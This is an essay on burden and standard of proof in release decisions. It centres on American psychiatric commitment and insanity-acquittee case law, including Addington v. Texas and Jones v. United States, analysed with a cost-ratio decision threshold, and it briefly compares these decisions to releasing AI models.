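# Burden of proof and the absence of demonstrated danger in release decisions

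## Burden of proof, standard of proof and the cost of each error

A release decision settles whether someone leaves confinement, or whether a product or technology goes into general use. A judge makes one when a patient in a locked psychiatric hospital asks to go home. An AI company makes one when it chooses whether to let the public use a newly trained model. Whoever decides must judge in advance whether serious harm will follow. The evidence may show danger, safety or neither. In the psychiatric case, neither has been shown when the doctors cannot say whether the patient will hurt anyone.

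Under most release rules, a person is normally detained if proven dangerous and released if proven safe. The rules differ mainly in what happens when neither has been proved, which is the situation in many cases because the question is always about the future.

Most of the law on this concerns people with mental illness. An insanity verdict (not guilty by reason of insanity) means that a judge or jury found that the defendant did the act but was too mentally ill at the time to be criminally responsible for it. The defendant, now called an insanity acquittee, gets no prison sentence, but the state can usually send him to a secure hospital.

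Civil commitment is court-ordered confinement in a psychiatric hospital. It does not require a crime, and every American jurisdiction allows it. According to Mossman, Schwartz and Elam in *Risky Business versus Overt Acts* (2011), the typical statute covers people whose serious mental disorder grossly impairs their functioning, but only if clear and convincing evidence shows that they pose a risk of harm to themselves or others. More than twenty jurisdictions also use civil commitment to keep certain sex offenders in custody after their prison terms end.

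At a release hearing, a court asks whether the grounds for confinement still hold. After hearing from the hospital and from experts, it can order discharge, continued confinement or conditional release, in which the person lives in the community under supervision and returns to custody if he breaks the conditions.

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, or ask it for the difficult steps in making a pathogen, and record how far it gets. Model release means letting outsiders use the model. A developer can offer the model as an online service and switch the service off later. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but nobody can take those back once other people have copied them.

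### The legal terms

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. American law has three main standards. Preponderance of the evidence, which governs ordinary lawsuits about money, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt governs criminal trials. Clear and convincing evidence lies between them, and courts use it where more than money is at stake, for instance in fraud claims.

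A presumption is a fact that the decision-maker must assume until someone rebuts it. The best known is the presumption that a criminal defendant is innocent. The default is the outcome when neither side has proved its case. For a person in custody, the default is either continued detention or release.

Suppose two psychiatrists examine a confined man and both testify that they can't tell whether he is dangerous. He goes home if the state has to prove that he is dangerous, but stays confined if he has to prove that he is safe. The man and the testimony are the same in both cases, so the burden of proof decides the outcome. A presumption can have the same effect. If the law presumes that someone who was dangerous last year is dangerous now, he must produce evidence to get out, even if the state produces none to keep him.

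### Where a threshold comes from

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, offers one answer to how sure a court should be before it holds someone. According to Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, the legal scholars Kaplan and Cullison independently developed this approach in the late 1960s. They had criminal convictions in mind, but the reasoning also applies to preventive confinement.

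Let p be the probability that the person is dangerous. The court can make two mistakes. It can release someone dangerous, at a cost C_R, or it can hold someone safe, at a cost C_D. If it releases, it pays C_R only if the person turns out to be dangerous, so the expected cost of release is p × C_R. If it holds, it pays C_D only if he was safe all along, so the expected cost of holding is (1 − p) × C_D. Holding is the better choice when release has the higher expected cost:

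p × C_R > (1 − p) × C_D

Rearranging for p gives the threshold:

p > C_D / (C_D + C_R)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a year of liberty. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If releasing a dangerous person is ten times worse than holding a safe one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If holding a safe person is three times worse than releasing a dangerous one, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%.

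The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Read as a statement about how bad each error is, this maxim gives a probability threshold of about 91%. The ratio can be reversed when the aim is prevention. The psychologist John Monahan suggested in 1977 that it might be better to commit ten harmless people for three days than to let one person go free who kills someone in that time, which gives a threshold of 9%. Jellema contrasts this with a case in which a court locks a person up for two years to prevent an assault that would leave the victim mostly unhurt, and finds it reasonable to flip the ratio back. So "dangerous" might require a probability of 9% in one case and 91% in another, depending on how long the confinement lasts and how bad the feared harm is.

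The law professor Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that the formula counts only mistakes, although correct decisions have consequences too. A man whom the court rightly judges dangerous still loses his liberty for something he hasn't done yet. The formula can account for this if C_R is how much worse it is to release a dangerous person than to hold him, and C_D is how much worse it is to hold a safe person than to release him. Both then measure the difference between two outcomes for the same person, and the formula stays the same.

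With this repair, saying that a false conviction is ten times worse than a false acquittal is not enough to set the standard of proof, which also depends on the value of correct verdicts. Jellema reports that Laudan and Saunders compared several proposals that share the ten-to-one assumption but value correct verdicts differently. The resulting criminal standards range from 55% to 95%.

Jellema applies the fuller version to an imaginary treatment centre that can hold repeat violent offenders for up to two years. On a scale from 0 for the best outcome to −1 for the worst, releasing a safe person scores 0 and releasing a dangerous one scores −1. Jellema first scores holding a safe person at −0.1 and holding a dangerous one at −0.05. These values put the threshold for holding someone at roughly a 10% probability of danger, which Jellema rejects as far too low. Jellema then treats two years of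 needless confinement as nearly as bad as the crime, scoring it at −0.7, and scores holding a dangerous person at −0.35. This raises the threshold to about 52%, which Jellema accepts.

Jellema kept calculating until the result was a number that already seemed reasonable, which is a bit awkward. Jellema is open about this and calls the method reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree. The method seems fine for making one's assumptions visible, but it won't settle disagreements between people who start with different ideas of what is reasonable.

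People disagree about how bad each error is. Jellema describes a study by Scurich and John in which former mental patients and psychiatrists compared using restraints needlessly in a psychiatric hospital with failing to use them when necessary. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures, while the median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the formula, those ratios put the patients' threshold for using restraints above 99% and the psychiatrists' at 12.5%. Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, asked people to choose between three days in a psychiatric hospital and an attack by someone with a knife. Most chose the hospital, but a substantial minority preferred the attack.

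Judges also disagree. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, asked 26 judges how likely violence would have to be before they would order short-term commitment. Their threshold as a group was 26%, which implies they considered a mistaken release nearly three times as bad as a mistaken short commitment. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 56%. The formula is arithmetically sound, but it requires a judgment about how bad each error is, and there is no agreement on that.

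### What shifting the burden does

Courts don't attach a number to "clear and convincing". This section treats it as 75% for illustration, and nothing below depends on the exact figure.

Suppose the evidence as a whole puts a man's probability of being dangerous at 40%. If the state must prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, it has to show a probability above 75%, so he goes free. If he bears the burden under the same standard, he has to show a 75% probability that he is safe. That requires a probability of danger no higher than 25%, so he stays in custody.

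The burden decides the case for everyone between 25% and 75%. It makes no difference to someone at 10%, who leaves under either rule, or to someone at 90%, who stays under either. The width of that band depends on the standard. Under a preponderance standard it shrinks to almost nothing, because each side needs only to get past 50%, and the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the standard were 91%, the band would stretch from 9% to 91%. A high standard therefore greatly favors whichever side doesn't have the burden.

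Under the cost formula, holding people only when their probability of being dangerous is above 75% makes sense if needless confinement is three times as bad as mistaken release. Holding everyone above 25% makes sense if mistaken release is three times as bad as needless confinement. Moving the burden of proof while keeping the same standard therefore changes the implied cost ratio by a factor of nine. A legislature can do this by rewriting one clause about who must prove what, and the statute will still contain the reassuring words "clear and convincing evidence".

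### Addington v. Texas

The leading American case on the standard of proof for civil commitment is Addington v. Texas, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1979. Between 1969 and 1975, Texas committed Frank O'Neal Addington to mental hospitals seven times temporarily and three times indefinitely. In December 1975, police arrested him for "assault by threat" against his mother, and she petitioned for another indefinite commitment.

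The jury trial lasted six days. The state's witnesses described Addington's serious delusions, threats against his parents, assaults in hospital and substantial damage to property. Two psychiatrists concluded that he was probably dangerous. Addington disputed none of the underlying facts and admitted that he was mentally ill, but he argued that these facts gave no substantial basis for predicting that he would be dangerous.

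The trial judge told the jurors to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and they found against Addington. He argued on appeal that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. An intermediate Texas court agreed, but the Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court held, without dissent, that the Constitution requires the state to justify indefinite commitment by at least clear and convincing evidence of both illness and danger.

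Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion starts from the idea that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. A preponderance standard divides it about equally, which is acceptable when two private parties are fighting over money. Burger thought this unacceptable here because a mistaken commitment injures the individual much more than a mistaken release harms the state. In the formula's terms, C_D is larger than C_R, so the threshold has to be above 50%. Burger added that Texas had no interest in confining people who were not ill or not dangerous, so a standard that confined more of them did the state little good. He also worried that jurors might commit someone because of a few episodes of odd behaviour of a kind everybody shows at times.

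Burger's argument is weakest in its comparison of harms. He weighed the injury to the patient against the harm to the state. But if a released patient kills someone, the main loss falls on the victim, and that loss isn't obviously smaller than a period in hospital. The opinion recognises the state's authority to protect the community but doesn't try to estimate how likely or how bad the worst outcomes are. Someone with Monahan's example in mind could accept everything Burger wrote about dividing the risk of error and still think the individual should bear more of it.

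Burger gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Commitment isn't punishment. Doctors, relatives and friends keep watching the patient, so they have more chances to correct a mistake than a convicted prisoner's jailers do. A seriously ill person who goes without treatment is hardly free in the way that a wrongly acquitted defendant is, so Blackstone's preference for letting people go applies with less force.

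Burger's remaining reason was that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain. He doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous. This is odd, because the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, and poor evidence doesn't make either mistake less bad. If psychiatrists can't reach the required certainty, the natural conclusion would be that the state loses more often. Burger was unwilling to accept that because he thought many patients desperately needed treatment, so his argument from uncertainty depends on his claim about the harm of going without it. The law article *Clear but Unconvincing* rejects the compromise and argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the lower standard violates patients' liberty, harms their health and does nothing for public safety. About a dozen jurisdictions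 already required such proof in 1979, and the Court left them free to continue.

Burger acknowledged that he had found no study comparing how jurors apply all three standards, and he thought their practical effects might be unknowable. He still considered the choice of standard worth making, partly for its effect on verdicts and partly because it expresses the value that a society places on liberty.

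The rule in Addington doesn't extend to everyone in a psychiatric hospital. In Jones v. United States (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, for insanity acquittees. But as Ellis recounts in *Limits on the State's Power to Confine "Dangerous" Persons*, the Court put the burden back on the state in Foucha v. Louisiana (1992) for an acquittee who was no longer mentally ill.

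### "Dangerous" is itself a probability

The discussion so far has treated danger as a fact about a person that is either true or false, and that the court believes to some degree. That works for guilt, because the defendant either fired the gun or didn't. But a dangerous person is someone who is likely enough to cause serious enough harm. The definition itself includes a probability, and the standard of proof adds a second.

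In *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, the law professor Fredrick Vars (2012) asks whether a one percent chance of a future crime could count as clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. It could if a statute sets no minimum chance, or a tiny one. Suppose the law called anyone with at least a 1% chance of reoffending dangerous. A court might then be almost certain both that a man was dangerous and that he would never hurt anybody. Now suppose the 40% in the earlier example is the man's chance of committing a violent crime. If "dangerous" means a chance above 50%, the state can't hold him. If it means a chance above 30%, and the evidence for his 40% is solid, the state can prove its case to a very high standard. The protection that Addington's standard of proof provides therefore depends on how dangerousness is defined, so Vars argues that courts must set the standard and the definition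 together.

Legal definitions are loose about how likely harm must be. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* collects some of the wordings. The American Psychiatric Association proposed "likely to cause harm to others" for civil commitment, and the American Bar Association proposed "a substantial risk of serious bodily harm to others" for insanity acquittees. In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014) reviewed the sex offender statutes and the court decisions that interpret them. Iowa's statute defines "likely" as more likely than not, while Minnesota's courts require "highly likely". The highest court in Massachusetts refused to tie the word to any number, and Texas had no decision explaining it.

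Knighton and colleagues also surveyed 153 jurors who had just finished deliberating in 14 real commitment trials in Texas. Of these jurors, 81.7% said that a 15% chance of reoffending made a person "likely" to reoffend, and 53.6% said the same of a 1% chance. Texas prosecutors charged 3.2% of released sex offenders with a new sexual offence within about five years, and the true rate of reoffending must be higher because some offences never come to light. A juror who considers a 1% chance enough would therefore consider the average released sex offender in Texas "likely" to reoffend.

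Knighton and colleagues think the jurors were responding more to how terrible the crime would be than to how probable it was. The formula gives that reading some support, since a 1% threshold is correct for anyone who thinks a mistaken release is 99 times worse than a mistaken commitment. But jurors who had heard lower risk estimates at trial were more willing to call a low chance "likely". If they were applying a fixed view of how bad each error is, the estimate they heard shouldn't have made a difference. Some may have reached a verdict first and then interpreted "likely" to fit it, though the survey can't establish that.

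As a remedy, Vars used decision theory, with assumptions that favour the government, to calculate the lowest likelihood of reoffending that could justify commitment. Only one of the twenty jurisdictions with sex offender commitment required a likelihood close to that, and he concluded that states had detained thousands of people under unconstitutional standards. He also gave the second layer of probability a concrete meaning, as Jellema explains. Risk-assessment instruments estimate a person's chance of reoffending from factors such as age and past offences, and those estimates have margins of error. If the law requires 90% confidence that the true chance is at least 50%, the predicted chance must be 65% or more, based on the data Vars used for one such instrument. A less accurate instrument would need to predict a higher chance.

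The law professor Christopher Slobogin has called this kind of two-layer rule a possible "sleight of hand", because the high standard sounds like strong proof that the person will offend but measures only confidence in the prediction. He prefers to multiply the layers, so that a 51% chance proved to 90% certainty becomes roughly 45%. He is right that great confidence in a small risk doesn't make the risk large. But this seems to be a reason to set openly how large the risk must be, which is what Vars asked for.

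Janus, a law professor who had represented a man in one of the Minnesota commitment cases, observed in the 1990s that the Supreme Court had given little guidance on how far preventive confinement may go. In *In re the Detention of Brooks*, state court judges disagreed over whether a statute that required only that a person be "likely" to reoffend met the standard in *Addington*.

Several state legislatures have avoided the question by requiring an overt act rather than a probability, meaning that the person must have harmed someone, tried to, or threatened to. Under such a rule, a high score on a risk instrument isn't enough, however accurate the instrument. Mossman and colleagues asked whether a court could properly commit someone who had done nothing violent, purely because of a high score. They concluded that it might be able to in some jurisdictions, but probably not in most.

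## What an insanity verdict shows about a person's present condition

An insanity verdict normally includes a finding that the defendant committed the act, so an acquittee has usually met the requirement of an overt-act law. But the state confines him for his present condition, and the trial covers his state of mind only during the act, which may have been a year or more earlier. His mental illness then doesn't establish that he is still ill at the time of the verdict, or that the illness makes him dangerous now. A court has to hold a new inquiry into those questions or assume the answers.

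### The presumption that insanity continues

The traditional assumption was that insanity, once established, continues until somebody proves recovery. In 1955, a committee reviewing the insanity laws of Washington, D.C., adopted a modern form of it. Justice Harlan (1962) recounts in *Lynch v. Overholser* that the committee was reacting to *Durham v. United States*, a 1954 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington had widened the insanity defence. People feared that many more defendants would be acquitted and go straight home. The committee knew of no recent case in which the District had failed to send a person acquitted by reason of insanity to a hospital. It still recommended automatic commitment, partly for "the public's peace of mind", and thought it fair to presume that the insanity continued until someone could show recovery.

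Congress, which made the District's laws, followed the recommendation. The 1955 statute required judges to send every insanity acquittee to a mental hospital, and it did not require a finding that the person was ill on the day of the verdict.

Justice Tom Clark, who dissented in *Lynch*, traced automatic commitment back to 1800, when an English court acquitted James Hadfield of trying to kill the king but sent him back to prison for the safety of society. Parliament then made commitment to a mental institution automatic after an insanity acquittal for a felony. By Clark's count, twelve American states had automatic commitment in 1962, though Michigan's rule covered only murder and Massachusetts's only murder and manslaughter. Twenty-eight others, a majority of the states, allowed commitment only if a judge or jury found that the person was still insane or would be dangerous if released.

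The presumption that insanity continues is reasonable for a chronic disease but weak for a brief breakdown. It also depends on someone having established that the person was insane in the first place. An acquittal in the federal courts, including those in Washington, didn't mean that anyone had established this.

### Davis v. United States and the weak verdict

The reason was the U.S. Supreme Court's 1895 decision in *Davis v. United States*. Dennis Davis had killed Sol Blackwell in Indian Territory, apparently after lying in wait for him. The jail's physician and several people who had known Davis for years testified that he was of unsound mind and that people had always called him half crazy. The trial judge told the jurors that the law presumes everyone sane, so Davis had to prove his insanity to their reasonable satisfaction. They convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to hang.

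The Supreme Court held that the instruction was wrong because jurors can't convict if all the evidence leaves them with a reasonable doubt about whether the defendant could tell right from wrong or understand what he was doing. Under the resulting rule, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Burden of Proving Insanity*, once the defendant had introduced some evidence of insanity, the government had to prove him sane beyond a reasonable doubt.

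Requiring the prosecution to prove sanity beyond a reasonable doubt protects defendants, but it makes an insanity acquittal hard to interpret. If jurors think it 90% likely that a man was sane when he fired the gun, and a 10% doubt is reasonable, they have to acquit him "by reason of insanity". A man whom every witness considers floridly psychotic would receive the same verdict.

The government's lawyers in *Davis* raised a version of this problem, borrowing an argument from an earlier Tennessee case. They argued that the state couldn't send a defendant to an asylum merely because his sanity was in doubt, so in all doubtful cases he would have to be "turned loose upon the country". Sixty years later, Congress provided for committing people to hospital because of doubt about their sanity, which those lawyers had assumed nobody could do.

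*Isaac v. United States*, which Harlan cited in *Lynch*, shows how such a verdict could come about. Isaac cut the throats of two small boys, the sons of the woman he was involved with, and one of them died. The prosecution proved the crime but presented no evidence about his mental condition. The appeals court held that any reasonable person must have had a doubt about his sanity, so the trial judge should have directed an acquittal by reason of insanity. Isaac may well have been very ill, but the ruling rested on the prosecution's failure to prove that he was sane.

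### Lynch, Bolton and Waite

The petitioner in *Lynch* passed two worthless cheques for $50 each in 1959. A hospital found him unfit for trial, treated him for a few weeks, and then reported that he could stand trial but had been suffering from manic depressive psychosis at the time of the crime. Lynch tried to plead guilty. The trial judge refused the plea and heard a hospital doctor testify for the prosecution that mental illness had caused the crime. The judge then acquitted Lynch as insane over his objection and committed him indefinitely.

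Harlan, a grandson of the Justice Harlan who wrote *Davis*, compared this with the government's burden before trial. To commit Lynch then, over his objection, the government would have had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that he was ill at that time. After trial, on the government's reading of the 1955 statute, a reasonable doubt about his sanity at some earlier date would be enough. Harlan accepted that a proven criminal act is strong evidence that someone threatens the public peace, but he didn't think that such an act and a mere doubt about past sanity together justified indefinite commitment to a mental hospital.

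The Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly, so that automatic commitment applied only to defendants who had themselves relied on insanity. Harlan suggested two reasons why Congress might treat those defendants differently. They had used insanity to escape punishment, so they could fairly bear the burden of proving recovery, and the prospect of commitment might discourage false pleas. The second reason gives no grounds for thinking that an acquittee is ill, because it concerns defendants who plead insanity when they are not ill.

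Clark objected that Congress had meant what it wrote, and that the decision would encourage people who had been insane to plead guilty to crimes for which they weren't responsible. He also noted that the last medical report on Lynch had recommended more treatment. The report is a good reason to think Lynch was still ill, but it came from a psychiatrist who had examined him, not from the verdict. The government could have used the same report at a civil commitment hearing.

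A year later the D.C. Circuit (1963), the federal appeals court that had decided *Durham*, took the point further in the case of Fisher, who was charged with mailing threats. It stated that his acquittal was not a ruling that he had been insane at the time of the offence, and a footnote added that it was not a ruling that he had been insane at any other time. On 26 May 1961 a doctor had reported that Fisher was presently of sound mind. On 2 June the trial court acquitted him by reason of insanity and sent him to hospital anyway. The psychiatrists never agreed about him. One testified in 1962 that he would be dangerous if released, while others had advised the government that he wasn't ill enough for civil commitment.

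Unlike the men in *Lynch* and the Fisher case, Gerald Bolton asked for an insanity verdict at his trial in 1966. Prosecutors had charged him the year before with using a car without permission and transporting a stolen one. Bolton had taken cars repeatedly since he was a teenage patient at St. Elizabeths, the public mental hospital in Washington. Between the offence and the trial, a New York hospital treated him for about five months and discharged him with the note "Condition: Recovered". St. Elizabeths considered him mentally ill by the time of the trial. The court acquitted him and committed him automatically, without deciding which hospital was right.

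In *Bolton v. Harris*, Chief Judge Bazelon (1968) distinguished three questions that are all called sanity. Competence to stand trial depends on whether the defendant can follow the proceedings and help his lawyer at the time of trial. Criminal responsibility depends on his condition during the act, and commitment depends on whether he is ill and dangerous now. A person can be insane for one of these purposes and not for another, so an insanity acquittal gives the court no finding on the present illness and danger that are supposed to justify confinement. Bazelon noted that under the statute a patient could conceivably spend his whole life in hospital without a judge ever deciding that he was ill.

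Bazelon conceded in a footnote that one could reasonably presume an acquittee to be presently insane. But he compared this to *Specht v. Patterson* (1967), in which Colorado had convicted a man of taking indecent liberties and then given him an indeterminate sentence as a threat to the public. Presuming that such a man was a threat would have been just as reasonable, yet the Supreme Court required a full hearing. On this view, even a reasonable presumption does not replace a hearing.

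He also rejected the argument about false pleas, because courts don't normally deny a right to everyone for fear that a few will abuse it. The verdict was still a good reason to examine the acquittee, since it meant there was a reasonable doubt about his sanity during the crime, and the state could hold him for as long as the examination took. After that, the state had to give him a hearing much like a civil commitment hearing. The court could commit him only if it was found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that illness made him likely to injure someone. In *United States v. Brown*, an example of the new procedure, the acquittee demanded a jury, and the jury found him presently ill under that standard.

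*Bolton* applied only to Bolton himself and to future commitments, which left out people like Gilbert Waite. In 1961 Waite was acquitted by reason of insanity on a charge of assault with a dangerous weapon three years earlier, and the court automatically committed him to a hospital. In 1969 he filed for habeas corpus, asking a court to rule on whether his detention was legal. He lost because he hadn't met his burden of proof. By the time his appeal was decided, he had been under commitment for about twelve years, longer than the ten-year maximum prison sentence he could have received.

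Judge McGowan (1973), in *Waite v. Jacobs*, explained that the old presumption depends on earlier proof, since it is rational to assume that a condition persists if somebody has proved that it exists. A civilly committed patient can fairly bear the burden when he asks to leave because the government has already proved that he was ill and dangerous. In the years since Waite's acquittal, the government had never had to prove this about him, even by a preponderance of the evidence. The judge in 1961 had only doubted whether Waite was sane in 1958. Waite was also subject to a civil commitment order from 1952, but the hospital had apparently discharged him from its rolls after he escaped the next year. McGowan assumed that the order no longer had any effect and left the trial judge to check.

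McGowan illustrated the point with two imaginary people, for whom the evidence about mental health is inconclusive and always will be. The first committed a criminal act, and a jury acquitted him because it doubted his sanity. He is in hospital and will never be released, because he can't prove that he is sane. The government once tried to commit the second civilly but failed because it couldn't prove that he was ill, and he will never be hospitalized.

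The acquittee in this example has committed a criminal act and the other person hasn't, which McGowan thought might justify treating them differently for a while. An acquittee may have been partly responsible for what he did, and the law might take account of that. But even a fully responsible offender goes free when his sentence ends, so McGowan couldn't see how partial responsibility could justify a heavier burden after that date. He didn't rule on the question, because the key Supreme Court decisions had come out after oral argument and the government had had no chance to respond to them. The court instead sent the case back to the trial judge.

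### Moving the burden to the defendant

By then Congress had shifted the burden of proof. Since 1970 a defendant in the District has had to prove his insanity by a preponderance of the evidence, so he now loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. An acquittal therefore means that the judge or jury thought he was probably insane during the act, which gives the presumption at least some basis.

In *Leland v. Oregon* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed Oregon to make defendants prove their insanity beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court treated *Davis* as a rule for the federal courts only. It noted that about twenty states already put the burden on the accused, though only Oregon set the standard that high. A verdict of "not guilty by reason of insanity" could therefore mean that the jury merely doubted the defendant's sanity in a federal court, but was nearly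 certain of the defendant's insanity in Oregon. Congress has since changed the federal rule, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a federal defendant must now prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence.

The probability that an acquittee is still ill at the verdict depends on the burden of proof at trial. It equals a × s, where a is the probability that he was insane during the act and s is the probability that the illness, if he had it, has lasted until the verdict. Suppose that s is 70%, and that a 10% probability of insanity is just enough to require an acquittal under *Davis*. The weakest proper verdict then gives 10% × 70% = 7%. Under the District's newer rule, the weakest verdict requires a probability of insanity of about 50%, which gives 50% × 70% = 35%.

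The same sum works for the stricter rules, taking clear and convincing evidence as 75% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt as 90%:

| Rule at the trial | Lowest probability of insanity during the act | Lowest probability that the illness persists |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution must prove sanity beyond a reasonable doubt | 10% | 7% |
| Defendant must prove insanity by a preponderance | 50% | 35% |
| Defendant must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence | 75% | about 53% |
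| Defendant must prove insanity beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 63% |

These figures are minimums, not estimates for actual acquittees. They assume the weakest evidence on which a jury could properly return the verdict, and in many cases the evidence is far stronger. They also leave out anyone who was sane during the act and has become ill since. The 70% is invented for the example, and a lower rate of persistence would lower every figure in the last column.

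Moving the burden of proof to the defendant raises the minimum probability that he is ill now fivefold, but only to 35%. Proving that he was probably insane at the time of the offense therefore doesn't show that he is probably ill now. With a persistence rate of 70%, the jury would have to be more than 71% sure of the past insanity before present illness became more likely than not. Even complete certainty about the past would make present illness only 70% likely, short of the 75% used here for clear and convincing evidence. To meet the standard that *Addington* set for civil commitment, the state would need evidence about the person's current condition or good evidence that his particular illness lasts.

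### Jones v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the District's newer rule in *Jones v. United States* (1983). On 19 September 1975, police arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store. The charge was attempted petit larceny, which carried a maximum of one year in prison. The court sent him to St. Elizabeths to assess whether he was fit for trial. In March 1976 a hospital psychologist reported that Jones was fit, that he had paranoid schizophrenia, and that the attempted theft was the product of his illness. Jones pleaded insanity and the government didn't contest it. On 12 March the judge found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to St. Elizabeths.

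District law gave Jones a hearing within 50 days, at which he had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. The hearing took place on 25 May, 74 days after the verdict. A staff psychologist testified that his illness was "still quite active" and that he was therefore still a danger to himself and others. His lawyer cross-examined her briefly, presented no evidence, and seems to have mainly wanted him moved to a less restrictive ward. The judge found Jones ill and dangerous and sent him back to the hospital.

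At a second hearing, in February 1977, Jones had a new lawyer and argued that he had now been in hospital for longer than the one year he could have spent in prison. He asked the court to release him or to commit him under the civil rules, which would have given him a jury and required the government to prove illness and danger by clear and convincing evidence. The judge refused. The District's appeals court ruled against him, then for him, then against him again, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four.

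Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, reasoned that the verdict establishes that the defendant committed a criminal act and did so because of mental illness. He inferred from the act that Jones was dangerous. The court had found beyond a reasonable doubt that Jones committed it, and Powell thought this concrete evidence at least as persuasive as any prediction a psychiatrist might make at a civil commitment hearing. He also inferred that the illness continued, since he thought it common sense that someone whose mental illness was serious enough to lead to a crime is likely to remain ill.

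Jones argued that trying to steal a jacket isn't dangerous. Powell answered that the Court had never required violence, that a danger to property counts, and that thefts often turn violent when the thief tries to get away. Jones also argued that Congress had cited no evidence that mentally ill people who commit one crime are likely to do something dangerous later. Powell didn't cite any either. He answered that psychiatry was too uncertain for Congress's power to depend on its research, and that courts should defer to any reasonable legislative judgment under such uncertainty.

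Jones also relied on *Addington*, which Powell distinguished. The Court had worried in that case that a jury might commit someone for merely odd behaviour, but a crime is by definition outside the range of acceptable conduct. An acquittee has also raised the insanity defence himself, so Powell was less worried about error. That seems fair here, since few people would fake insanity to avoid a one-year maximum sentence and risk an indefinite stay in a mental hospital. It is less convincing when the alternative is a life sentence. Powell added that if the Court required clear and convincing proof of insanity, legislatures would probably make defendants meet that standard at trial, which would do little to help them.

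Powell thought the one-year maximum didn't matter because the hospital wasn't punishing Jones. A sentence reflects how serious the crime was, while commitment lasts as long as the person remains ill and dangerous. An acquittee who had recovered could leave within 50 days even if he had done something terrible, and one who had done something trivial might stay for years.

The majority's argument about illness is reasonable for Jones himself. He had been diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, and a psychologist had testified that it was active. After one of the appeals court's rulings freed him, the authorities had to recommit him within two weeks on an emergency basis. But the Court approved automatic commitment for everyone with the same verdict, including people whose evidence barely reached 50%. Powell relied on the 50-day hearing to release anyone who had recovered, but the acquittee bears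 the burden of proof there, so the hearing doesn't help McGowan's hypothetical patient, about whom the evidence is inconclusive.

The inference from the act to danger is weaker, and Powell's broad definition of danger doesn't make it sufficient for confinement. If danger includes stealing another jacket, Jones may well have been likely to do something dangerous. But wrongly releasing him would then mean the loss of a jacket, while wrongly holding him would mean years in a locked hospital, so the cost formula would put the threshold for confinement close to 100%. If the feared harm is much worse, the threshold falls, but one attempted theft is poor evidence that he would cause it.

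When the Court deferred to Congress in *Jones*, it again resolved the uncertainty of psychiatry against the individual. In *Addington*, that uncertainty had been a reason not to make the state prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and in *Jones* it became a reason not to make the state prove present illness or danger at all before commitment.

### The dissents in Jones

Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, agreed that the government can act under uncertainty. He thought the dispute was about who should bear the risk of error, and for how long. An insanity verdict concerns one moment in the past, while commitment requires a judgment about the present and the future. Brennan thought the verdict was an inadequate substitute for proof of present illness and danger, particularly when the crime was a single nonviolent misdemeanour.

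Brennan's best argument relied on *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). New York had tried to commit a prisoner whose sentence for assault was ending and whom doctors had certified insane, using fewer safeguards than other patients received. The Court held that the state had to treat him like any other candidate for commitment, so a crime and an illness together did not justify fewer safeguards. Jones's verdict added only that his illness had caused his crime. Brennan found no research suggesting that mentally ill people are more likely to repeat an act that their illness caused than one that it didn't.

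Powell's opinion doesn't really answer this. An untreated delusion that led to one attack may plausibly lead to another, but that depends on the delusion and the attack, and the District's rule covered every insanity verdict. Brennan also pointed out that some conditions that satisfy the insanity defence are short-lived, which is why the law has long recognised temporary insanity.

Brennan cited reviews which found that even the best attempts to identify dangerous people had been wrong about two times in three. Nearly all the errors were predictions of danger that didn't come true, so roughly one in three people identified as dangerous actually is. Under the formula for weighing mistaken releases against mistaken commitments, a one-in-three chance justifies confinement only if a mistaken release is more than twice as bad as a mistaken commitment. Many people would accept that ratio when the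 feared harm is a killing, so the error rate doesn't by itself show that the state should release everyone. But a one-in-three chance is far below the clear and convincing evidence standard. And if a third of those who are still ill are dangerous, the 35% floor for present illness becomes a floor of about 12% for being both ill and dangerous.

Even one in three is too high for someone like Jones. The research that Brennan relied on found some predictive value in a consistent pattern of violence, which Jones's record did not show. Almost nobody had studied whether a nonviolent crime predicts later danger. Brennan doubted that one attempt to shoplift predicted further shoplifting, let alone violence. One study he cited found that former mental patients with a single earlier arrest were slightly less likely than the general population to be arrested for a violent crime. He added that the longer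 an acquittee goes without repeating the act, the less likely he is to repeat it, even if he remains ill.

Brennan would have let the government use the verdict as evidence at every commitment and release hearing, and he did not object to holding acquittees automatically for 50 days. He would also have let the verdict alone justify confinement for a limited period, which Jones himself put at the maximum sentence for the crime. After that, the government would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, as it would for anyone else. He expected Jones would probably stay in hospital under this rule too, if the government could meet that burden.

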